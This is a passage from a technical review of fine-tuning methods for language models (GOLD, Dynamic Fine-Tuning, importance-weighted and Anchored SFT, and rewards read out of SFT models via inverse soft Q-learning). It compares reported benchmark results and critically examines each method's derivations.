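Ji and colleagues instead interpret GOLD-style weights as giving an unbiased but high-variance estimate of the total variation distance between human and model text, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their derivation uses a single demonstrated token in place of the whole human distribution. Averaging such tokens over many demonstrations does give that distribution, but the average distance from the model's distribution to single tokens is only an upper limit on its distance to the human distribution.

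In the sky example, a model that copies human writing exactly has a true distance of 0, but its average distance to single human answers is 0.56. For a model that always writes "blue", both distances are 0.40. Minimising the average distance therefore favours the model that always writes "blue" over the exact copy.

### Whose prefixes does the model see?

Each training state in GOLD consists of a prompt and a prefix from a demonstration, as in SFT. Pang and He present GOLD as a way to maximise quality on prefixes that the model itself generates, which would address exposure bias directly, but the algorithm does not do this.

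The original product of ratios would have given more weight to human prefixes that the model was likely to write, but the per-token shortcut drops this correction. Levine and colleagues describe the same shortcut as using states from the data instead of from the policy, which biases the gradient but can perform reasonably in practice. Even the full product could not have accounted for the model's own flawed prefixes, because they are missing from the data.

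The ICLR Blog Track's walkthrough first states that GOLD trains on human histories, but later says that it suffers less from exposure bias because it trains on the model's own histories. The first statement matches the algorithm, and Pang and He's slides also give "sample from demonstrations" as the first step. The slides claim only that the weighting "intuitively" reduces exposure bias.

GOLD could plausibly help indirectly, by concentrating the model's probability on tokens that are already fairly likely, so that it chooses odd ones less often. If the chance of an odd token fell from 2% to 0.5% per step, the share of 50-token outputs without any would rise from 36% to 78%. Strange prefixes would then be rarer, but the model would be no better at recovering from one.

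### Ranking demonstrations without judging anything new

With positive multipliers, every version of GOLD makes the demonstrated tokens more probable, as SFT does. If each training prompt has one demonstration and the network is flexible enough to fit them all, the best policy on those prompts under either method is to reproduce each demonstration with certainty. The reward affects which tokens the model learns quickly and which it neglects when it can't fit everything. Pang and He describe GOLD as "essentially weighted MLE".

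GOLD computes no reward for outputs outside the demonstrations. As with SFT, the probability the model gives to a good paraphrase or a string of gibberish depends on how the network generalises. GOLD may still produce less gibberish than SFT, because it does not force the model to spread its probability over every unusual demonstration.

Restricting the reward to demonstrations also protects against bad outputs only if the demonstrations are sound. About 0.39% of the German–English pairs in Europarl have empty translations, and GOLD-δ would give each of these a return of 1, the same as any other demonstration. If the model had learned to end a translation immediately 0.39% of the time, the weight would reduce the influence of these examples to 0.0039, which is an advantage over SFT. But a lower bound of 0.1 on the weight, which protects rare good words, would make that influence about 26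 times as large.

Guo and colleagues warn that training only on existing text can be very sensitive to the quality of that text and gives the model no chance to explore. Their method can start with existing text and then add the model's own samples. The user supplies the reward function, such as a score for whether one sentence follows from another, and that function has to rate whatever the model writes.

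## Does weighting demonstrations by the model's own confidence improve it?

GOLD weights each demonstrated token by the model's own probability for it, so low-probability tokens barely affect training. This should help when those tokens are mistakes or quirks and hurt when they are what the model needs to learn, and experiments have found both effects.

### GOLD's results in 2020

Pang and He tested GOLD on four tasks, all with demonstrations written by people. Two were news summarisation, one was German-to-English translation, and one was writing a question whose answer is a marked phrase in a passage. The table shows the question-writing results for a small network of about 10 million parameters.

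| Training | BLEU (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.23 | 29 |
| GOLD-δ (constant reward) | 14.96 | 111 |
| GOLD-p (sum of log-probabilities) | 15.93 | 149 |
| GOLD-s (sum of probabilities) | 16.10 | 158 |

BLEU is the word-overlap score from earlier sections. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability the model assigns to a token of unseen human text. SFT assigned these tokens a typical probability of 1 in 29, and GOLD-s assigned them 1 in 158.

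Perplexity and BLEU disagree even though both use the same human questions. Training with GOLD made many of the human tokens almost certain and left a long tail of others extremely improbable. Perplexity counts every human token, so the tail raises it, and this increase reflects a loss of recall. BLEU scores only what the model writes, and a model can write a good question without the words in the tail.

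With a constant reward, the confidence weights alone account for 0.73 of the 1.87 points that GOLD-s gained over SFT. The rest came from ranking the demonstrations by estimated human likelihood, so the ranking mattered more on this task. With BART, a pretrained network about 40 times as large, GOLD-s raised BLEU from 20.68 to 21.98, while perplexity rose only from 6.0 to 7.7.

Crowdworkers compared BART's questions for 200 passages. They preferred GOLD-s in 38.0% of cases and SFT in 28.5%, and called the rest ties. That is 76 wins to 57, and a gap at least this wide would turn up about one time in ten if people had no preference. The margins for the two summary tasks were wider (37.5% to 24.5% and 35.0% to 21.5%), but the workers judged only which summary was closer in meaning to the human-written one, without seeing the article.

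Pang and He also compared GOLD with on-policy training. Starting from the small SFT model, a policy gradient with BLEU as the reward scored 14.55, compared with 16.10 for GOLD-s, even though BLEU was also the test measure. Adding the same on-policy stage after GOLD-s raised its score to 16.38. The on-policy method was a weak baseline by later standards, because training was unstable unless they mixed in SFT updates, and BLEU can give a good question a low score if its wording differs from the human one.

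Pang and He tested for exposure bias by having people rate 736 questions of different lengths on a scale of 1 to 4. Ratings of the SFT model's questions fell once they passed 14 words, while ratings of GOLD-s's questions stayed fairly level. One of the SFT model's questions was "what was the name of the project that was not digitize to digitize?" When the SFT model continued human text instead of its own, its loss did not rise with position, which suggests that its own earlier words caused the drop in quality. Pang and He conclude that GOLD does not have exposure bias. But GOLD also trains on human prefixes, so the previous section's indirect explanation is more likely, that GOLD makes fewer odd choices.

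A simpler way to avoid odd choices is to take the SFT model's most probable token at every step. On development data, SFT scored 14.13 BLEU with this method and GOLD-s scored 16.06. When the models instead sampled from their 20 most probable tokens, SFT fell to 10.08 and GOLD-s only to 15.38. GOLD's lead was therefore 5.3 points with sampling and 1.9 without it, so SFT can get much of what GOLD adds under sampling by taking the most probable token, with no change to its training.

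The small drop under sampling also suggests that GOLD's samples for a single passage are very similar. Pang and He also measured variety by counting the distinct words across all the summaries of BBC articles. GOLD used 18,846, SFT 19,071 and people 23,674. These counts show that GOLD does not write the same summary for every article, but they don't measure how many different summaries it can write for one article.

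DeepMind also used a variant of GOLD to train AlphaCode, its system for programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the system performed at roughly the level of the median competitor. The paper attributes this mainly to generating and filtering a huge number of samples, and to network designs that made sampling efficient, so the contest result is weak evidence about GOLD.

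### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Five years after GOLD, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at almost the same update from the opposite direction. Pang and He had started from a policy gradient and adapted it to demonstrations. Wu and colleagues started from SFT and rewrote it as a policy gradient. If $y^*$ is the demonstration for a prompt, then

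$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ equals 1 if the model's output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The fraction acts as the reward. Suppose the demonstration is "blue" and the model writes "blue" once in 100 samples. Each match then gets a reward of 100, so the average reward over all samples is 1, the same as in ordinary SFT.

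Wu and colleagues call this a badly designed reward because it is almost always zero but becomes very large for demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability. They argue that this makes SFT unstable and prone to overfitting rare examples.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't establish that SFT is unstable. SFT computes the average directly instead of drawing these samples, so it never receives a reward of 0 or 100, and its push on a token's raw score never exceeds 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also treats SFT as reinforcement learning, but uses the simpler description from the first section, with a reward of +1 for each demonstration, and nothing in that description grows without bound. The identity does show how much SFT favours improbable demonstrations compared with a policy gradient that gives a reward of 1 for every match.

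Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying by the probability again:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is a demonstrated token, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the weight is held constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of each term is $-\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, so DFT maximizes the probabilities of demonstrated tokens instead of their logarithms.

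DFT makes the same update as GOLD-δ, except that it uses the current probability as the weight, with no minimum. In practice, GOLD refreshes its weights only every thousand steps or more and often keeps them above a minimum such as 0.1. DFT also leaves out the ranking of demonstrations, which provided most of GOLD's gain on question writing.

Wu and colleagues say that GOLD relies on an unknown distribution of demonstrations and on a restrictive assumption that each has probability $1/N$, whereas their own analysis links SFT to the policy gradient more formally. The derivations differ, but DFT has a similar assumption built in. Its term $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ treats one demonstration as the only correct output for its prompt, and under that condition GOLD's denominator becomes a constant 1.

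The policy-gradient derivation also explains less of DFT's success than one might expect. Taken literally, it calls for weighting each demonstration by the probability of the whole output, which is about $10^{-29}$ for 300 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. When Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, average accuracy went from 15.92% to 15.75%. Accuracy rose to 31.58% only when they weighted each token separately, an approximation they adopted for numerical stability.

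### Weighting by how much a token has gained

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, proposed another weight at about the same time. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the reasoning behind it. Let $u$ be the probability of an output under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model. The expected reward of the current model is then the average of $u$ times the reward over outputs from the reference. For any positive $u$,

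$$u \ge 1+\log u$$

Replacing $u$ by the right-hand side turns this average into the SFT objective on rewarded outputs, plus a constant. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when $u=1$ but loosens as $u$ moves away from 1. When an output has become ten times as likely, $u$ is 10 but the right-hand side is only 3.3.

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by giving more weight to outputs that have become more likely. In the version given in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a token's weight is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, kept between 0.2 and 1.8. DFT instead weights a token by its current probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.015 during training, its weight is 1.5 under iw-SFT and 0.015 under DFT. If another's rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the weights are 1.06 and 0.95. If the reference is the model before training,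 even an unlikely token starts with a weight of 1 under iw-SFT, and its weight stays at least that high unless its probability falls below its starting value.

Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. For a direct comparison, Wu and colleagues trained five small models on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection in which language models wrote or reformatted most of the solutions. The table gives average accuracy (%) on five sets of mathematics problems.

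| Model | Before | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 2.26 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.87 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 14.81 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 30.28 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 39.60 | 37.15 |

DFT improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.66 points, while SFT improved it by only 2.09 and made it worse on three of the five problem sets. Wu and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, and DFT stayed ahead at all four learning rates, so poor settings for SFT are unlikely to explain the gap.

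Sampling may explain part of DFT's lead over SFT. Each score is an average over 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. DFT makes a model more confident, and GOLD's lead was much larger under sampling than when both models output their most probable tokens. A fairer test would also run the SFT model at a lower temperature.

Better demonstrations also narrowed the gap. When Wu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on longer solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, it reached 29.16% with SFT and 38.19% with DFT. SFT on these solutions did almost as well as DFT had on the ordinary ones, though the model also trained on the longer solutions three times instead of once.

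DFT's effect on probabilities resembles GOLD's. SFT mostly raised the lowest probabilities of demonstrated tokens, whereas DFT raised some tokens' probabilities close to 1 and lowered others. The tokens it fitted least were generally commas and words such as "the" and "let". These matter little in a mathematical solution, which is one reason ignoring surprising tokens can do so little harm there.

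DFT lowered accuracy on factual questions. On Natural Questions, which pairs real users' queries with answers that people found in Wikipedia, accuracy was 31.24% before training, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT reinforces answers the model already considers likely, which doesn't help if the correct answer isn't one of them.

### Drift and the anchor

Zhu and colleagues found a related failure in medicine but explained it differently. DFT, like GOLD, gives tokens more weight as they become more probable. In their account, this concentrates training on a shrinking part of the demonstrations, and nothing keeps the model near its starting point. In their medical runs, KL divergence from the original model grew far larger with DFT than with their own method.

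Their method, Anchored SFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

$$L_{\text{ASFT}}=L_{\text{DFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.05. The original model is the first argument of the KL divergence, which makes this the forward KL. The penalty is therefore large when the new model gives almost no probability to tokens that were plausible under the original. This works against the collapse that confidence weighting encourages.

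The next table gives their average accuracies for different numbers of demonstrations. The medical runs trained Llama-2-7B on human-written exam questions and answers, and the mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-7B on NuminaMath-CoT.

| Training | Medicine, 10,000 | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
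| SFT with KL penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

Training with DFT on 10,000 medical examples made the model worse. (Another table in the same paper gives DFT an even lower score on these tests, 25.97.) With 100,000 examples, DFT overtook SFT, so it does not always fail on medical knowledge. The KL penalty helped DFT a great deal but helped SFT little or not at all, which supports the drift explanation.

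It is less clear whether Anchored SFT taught the model much medicine. Training on ten times as many examples did not improve its medical score. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, scored 42.25 on the same tests, almost exactly the same as Anchored SFT with 10,000 examples. Both methods may have mainly helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining.

Anchored SFT needed 88 gigabytes of memory, compared with 39 for SFT, because it keeps the original model loaded. It also took about a quarter longer. In the same medical comparison, iw-SFT scored 33.04, about the same as SFT, but took 8.3 hours instead of half an hour.

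The results for coding are hard to explain by subject alone. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 model-written examples. SFT raised its average score from 20.3 to 26.4, while DFT lowered it from 20.3 to 19.8. Wu and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised in code, on model-written answers to 10,000 prompts. On tests in several programming languages, SFT left its score at about 57.6, while DFT raised it to 62.3. The two studies used different datasets and tests, and their models also differed in programming ability before this training.

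### Why prior knowledge decides the matter

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, placed SFT and DFT in one family of losses:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes $-\log p$, the SFT loss. At $\alpha=1$ the loss is $1-p$, which gives the DFT update. The push on the raw score (the logit) of a demonstrated token is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. The table compares this push for a token with high probability under the model and one with low probability.

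| Training | Push at $p=0.9$ | Push at $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT ($\alpha\to0$) | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| DFT ($\alpha=1$) | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| GOLD-δ with a minimum weight of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 0.035 | about $10^{-20}$ |

SFT pushes the unexpected token about ten times as hard as the expected one, while DFT pushes it about a ninth as hard as the expected one. The push on the expected token is nearly the same in both methods, so they differ almost entirely in how hard they push the unexpected one. GOLD's minimum weight, which DFT dropped, makes the pushes on the two tokens about equal.

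Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" 1% of the time, and the demonstration has "Canberra". SFT pushes the model hard towards the right answer, while DFT barely changes it. If the two probabilities are swapped and the demonstration mistakenly has "Sydney", SFT pushes just as hard towards the wrong answer, and DFT's small update is now an advantage. Each method's gradient is the same size in both cases because it depends only on the model's probabilities, and a probability of 0.01 for the demonstrated answer doesn't show whether the model or the demonstration is wrong.

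If there are only two possible tokens and training adjusts their raw scores in small steps, DFT takes about 19 times as many steps as SFT to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. Most of those steps occur while the probability is still low, because DFT's updates are smallest there.

Li and colleagues tested this on tasks that differed in how well the model could predict the demonstrations before training. They used NuminaMath solutions, model-written medical reasoning, and program-generated puzzles in which words are drawn in large letters made of keyboard symbols. The accuracies below are averages for mathematics and medicine, and exact-match rates for the puzzles.

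| Task and model | Average probability of demonstrated tokens before training | SFT | Probability loss (as in DFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The probability loss clearly outperformed SFT in mathematics, made little difference in medicine and failed completely on the puzzles, where the model's existing predictions were of almost no use. SFT also did better on instructions in languages with little training data.

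These tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity, so it is useful to compare models of different sizes on the same task. Li and colleagues did this with general instruction data and found that SFT worked better at 3 billion parameters, while the probability loss worked better at 14 billion. In mathematics, the advantage of the probability loss grew as model size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

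They also isolated the effect of surprising tokens by training with the ordinary SFT loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 38.16%, slightly higher than with the probability loss. So leaving out the least expected tokens was enough to produce the gain in mathematics, which does not depend on the exact shape of DFT's weights or on its connection to reinforcement learning.

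This suggests checking the average probability that the model gives to the demonstrations before training on them. The check can mislead if the model is confidently wrong, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The average also combines tokens with different roles. A solution may be predictable except for a few words, which could be either an unusual phrasing or the one step the model could not have found by itself.

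### Ignoring what the model already knows

Giving more weight to tokens the model already finds likely can also cause problems. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1. Adding the demonstrations without weights sharply increased the model's entropy, a sign that they were disrupting its usual way of answering. Weighting tokens by their probability made the entropy collapse instead, so the model's answers varied too little for it to discover better ones.

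They therefore used $p(1-p)$ as the weight, which is small when the probability $p$ is near 0 or 1. The resulting push on the raw score is $p(1-p)^2$, which is 0.009 at a probability of 0.9, 0.0098 at 0.01, and largest at one third. This protects variety better than DFT, but it would still be slow to teach the model that Canberra is Australia's capital.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a whole demonstration when the model can already solve the problem. Before each update, the model attempts the problem twice, and a program checks its answers. The demonstration gets a weight of 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both do. The attempts are used only to set the weight, and the model trains on the demonstration. Two attempts give a rough estimate of how often the model solves a problem. If it succeeds half the time, the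 demonstration will get a weight of 0 in a quarter of cases.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones being trained, wrote the demonstrations, which were 10,000 solutions to multiple-choice problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.4% on MATH-500 after SFT and 79.0% after weighted training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 27.3% after SFT and 32.3% after weighted training. A 0.6-billion-parameter model improved on GPQA-Diamond but not on MATH-500. Random weights with the same average did worse than the success-based ones, so the benefit did not come simply from smaller updates.

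Wen and colleagues measure whether the model can solve the problem, while DFT uses the probability the model assigns to the next token, so the two methods are not opposites, though they may look it. A model can fail a problem and still assign a high probability to most of the demonstrated solution. One could weight such a demonstration heavily overall and still give less weight to its least probable tokens, although this risks ignoring the step that the model was missing. The success-based weight also needs a program that can check whether an answer is correct, so it can't be used for most letters and summaries.

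All these methods adjust how strongly the model learns from the demonstrations, and none of them scores outputs outside that set. Interpreting SFT as inverse Q-learning does lead to a score for those outputs.

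## Can a reward for new outputs be read out of a fine-tuned model?

An SFT model gives a probability to every output, including those nobody has demonstrated. With one assumption about how people choose what to write, those probabilities can be converted into rewards. Several researchers have concluded that SFT learns a reward function as a by-product, which can guide on-policy training without any ratings.

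### From probabilities to rewards

The assumption comes from maximum-entropy IRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that dates from 2008. It treats people as good but imperfect writers, who are exponentially more likely to write an output the higher its reward:

$$p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp R(x,y')}$$

Each extra point of reward makes an output about 2.7 times as likely. If people call the sky "blue" 60% of the time, "grey" 25% and "loud" 1%, then the reward for "blue" must be 0.88 points higher than for "grey" and 4.1 points higher than for "loud". A reward of zero for everything no longer fits, because it would mean that people write every ending equally often.

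Taking logarithms shows that $R(x,y)$ is $\log p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The assumption therefore makes how likely a human is to write an answer the measure of its quality, so common mistakes get too much reward and rare good answers get too little.

Some ambiguity remains. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a writer cares a lot about quality but is careless, or cares less and is more careful, so the scale of the reward is a convention. The division of the reward among the tokens is also open. Let $F(s)$ be any number attached to a state, called a potential, which is zero for every finished output. Then the reward

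$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+F(s_{t+1})-F(s_t)$$

has the same optimal policy as $r$. Suppose "is" earns −0.69 and "blue" earns −0.51. Giving the prefix "The color of the sky is" a potential of 2 changes these rewards to 1.31 and −2.51, but the total is still −1.20. Each potential is added once and subtracted once, except that of the prompt, which changes every output's total by the same amount.

In text, only one sequence of tokens can reach a given prefix. So if two token rewards give every output the same total, the running difference between them is a potential. Potentials therefore cover every way of dividing an output's total reward among its tokens. Even perfect knowledge of human writing would not show which token earned the reward.

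### Why SFT fits the same reward

To learn a reward under this assumption, one looks for the $R$ that makes the demonstrations most probable:

$$\max_R\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[R(x,y)-\log\sum_{y'}\exp R(x,y')\Big]$$

The sum runs over all outputs, so raising every reward by the same amount does not improve the objective. Computing the sum for an arbitrary reward function would require scoring about $10^{94}$ outputs for a single sentence.

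Inverse soft Q-learning avoids this by working one token at a time. It defines $Q(s,a)$ as the reward for a token plus the value of the state it leads to, where the value $V$ combines everything that could follow:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})+r(s_t,a_t),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$

A finished output has a value of zero. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, the probability of a token is then $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the same formula, and reading those scores as $Q$ gives

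$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The log-probability of a token is its reward plus a value term that acts as a potential and cancels along the output. Li, Vu and colleagues used this cancellation to prove that inverse soft Q-learning on demonstrations has the same objective as SFT if later rewards are not discounted and nothing else restricts the reward. Li, Xu and colleagues proved a similar result in *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) that also applies to pretraining. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that their proof assumes near-optimal demonstrations. *LC-ERD* (2026) reuses the derivation to obtain a reward for reasoning.

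Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, had already derived a token reward from a model trained on demonstrations ("teacher forcing" means training on human prefixes, as SFT does). They also pointed out that adding a constant to all the raw scores in a state changes the derived reward but not the probabilities. SFT therefore does not determine $V$, and a token's reward depends partly on arbitrary constants. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reformulated inverse soft Q-learning as maximum likelihood, which is plain SFT, plus a term that links successive time steps.

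The equivalence is correct, but it shows less than the phrase "SFT has learned a reward" suggests. Any model that assigns probabilities to outputs yields a reward this way, however badly it was trained. For a complete output, the reward is $\log p_{\text{MLE}}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This score can rank an empty translation above every good one, and the derivation gives a new argument for using it but doesn't change the ranking.

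### Training on log-probability alone

Li, Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a policy trained on this reward can fall short of the demonstrator. The bound grows in proportion to $H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the output length and $\epsilon$ is the model's largest error in log-probability over all states and tokens. For the original model, their bound grows with $H^2\epsilon$. They conclude that reinforcement learning removes the compounding errors of imitation.

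Comparing two upper limits does not show which policy is better, though. The theorem also concerns a policy that fully maximises the learned reward, and such a policy always writes the model's most probable output. The theorem can still hold if that output is empty, because by assumption the output people are most likely to write deserves the highest reward. Li, Xu and colleagues note that repeating the process with the new policy's own reward would gain nothing.

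Their experiment did improve the model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with a frozen copy of the same model providing the reward, and average accuracy on five test sets rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The reward came from the model's general training, not from a particular set of human demonstrations. In the example they print, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code without solving the problem, while the trained model gave a short, correct solution. A preference for short, probable outputs would help with this fault. They did not test whether choosing the original model's most probable tokens would have helped as much.

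They also used the reward to choose the better of two answers on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, the reward averaged 70.2%, about the same as the best of four reward models trained on preferences (70.1%). It scored 84.7% on chat and 91.2% on safety but was much closer to chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%).

### Subtracting an earlier model

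Li, Vu and colleagues found that plain log-probability made their models worse, which they attribute to its preference for short outputs. They therefore subtracted the log-probability that an earlier version of the same model gave to the token, which leaves the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. The reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. The next table gives made-up probabilities for three outputs.

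| Output | Halfway model | Final SFT model | Log-probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good sentence | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million | −13.8 | +0.69 |
| Empty | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | −0.69 |
| Gibberish | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-27}$ | −62.2 | +6.9 |

Log-probability ranks the empty output first because the good sentence shares its probability with a million other wordings. Both models divide probability this way, so the ratio of their probabilities cancels the effect and ranks the good sentence above the empty output. This is an advantage over $p_{\text{MLE}}$ that goes beyond correcting for length.

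Both models give the gibberish string almost no probability, and no demonstration determines whether that probability should be $10^{-27}$ or $10^{-30}$. The difference hardly affects the SFT loss, but it gives the string the highest reward in the table, while ranking by log-probability would have put it last.

The log-ratio also has a different optimal policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards the SFT model, the best policy is

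$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This continues the change SFT was making. If "loud" fell from 10% to 1% in the second half of training, with $\beta=1$ it falls further, to about 0.1%. Continuing is sensible if SFT stopped too early, but harmful if the model had begun to memorise quirks of its demonstrations.

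The successful experiments of Li, Vu and colleagues used a reward that subtracts $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ from the fine-tuned model's log-probability. The proof of equivalence with inverse Q-learning supports plain log-probability but does not cover this difference. Subtracting a potential changes the total by the same amount for every output of a prompt, but $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ varies between outputs.

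Subtracting the reference model's log-probability can also reverse the preference for short outputs. On text sampled from the SFT model, the average log-ratio per token equals the KL divergence from the SFT model to the reference, which is never negative. An extra token therefore raises the total reward on average, and raises it more the further apart the two models are.

### How well it works

Li, Vu and colleagues call their method Dense-Path REINFORCE. It samples outputs from the current policy, computes each token's log-ratio, and weights each token's update by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the output. They trained four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, whose answers come largely from language models, and used the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers after reinforcement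 learning to those of its SFT version on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with ties counting as half a win.

| Model | Log-ratio for each token | Same total, paid at the end | Value terms kept | No subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% |

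On two easier sets of prompts, the full method won between 57.3% and 66.8% of comparisons. Models trained without the subtraction, on the reward that the theory directly supports, lost to SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons. The results in the column with value terms are harder to explain. As Li, Vu and colleagues describe it, that reward also lacks the subtraction and has the same optimal policy as plain log-probability, yet it did much better. Either the training differed in some other way, or it stopped so far from the optimum that the optimum is a poor predictor of the outcome.

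The method stayed ahead on one prompt set when the researchers varied the sampling temperature of both models, so the gains did not come only from making the model more confident. But the researchers did not correct the win rates for length, and AI judges often favour longer answers.

They also give an example of how the reward varies by token. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation of overtime pay, the reward dropped sharply at the wrong digit and hardly changed for most other tokens. Demonstrations cannot determine how a total reward is divided among tokens, but this example suggests that the log-ratio's division can be useful, as do the better results from rewarding each token separately.

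*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model, before SFT, as the reference. It trains the fine-tuned model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. SFT used Tulu-v2-mix, which has 326,000 examples with both human and model-written answers, and the prompts for reinforcement learning came from a different dataset. These are the results for Mistral-7B.

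| Test | SFT | SFT for three times as long | Self-Rewarding PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 42.5% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 46.5% | 29.0% | 46.9% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 4.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 9.0% | 9.8% | 12.5% |

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare answers with those of a fixed reference model, so these win rates cannot be compared with the ones for Dense-Path REINFORCE. Longer SFT badly hurt performance in mathematics, while the new reward did not. With LLaMA3-8B, instruction-following accuracy rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, but accuracy on difficult science questions answered with written-out reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

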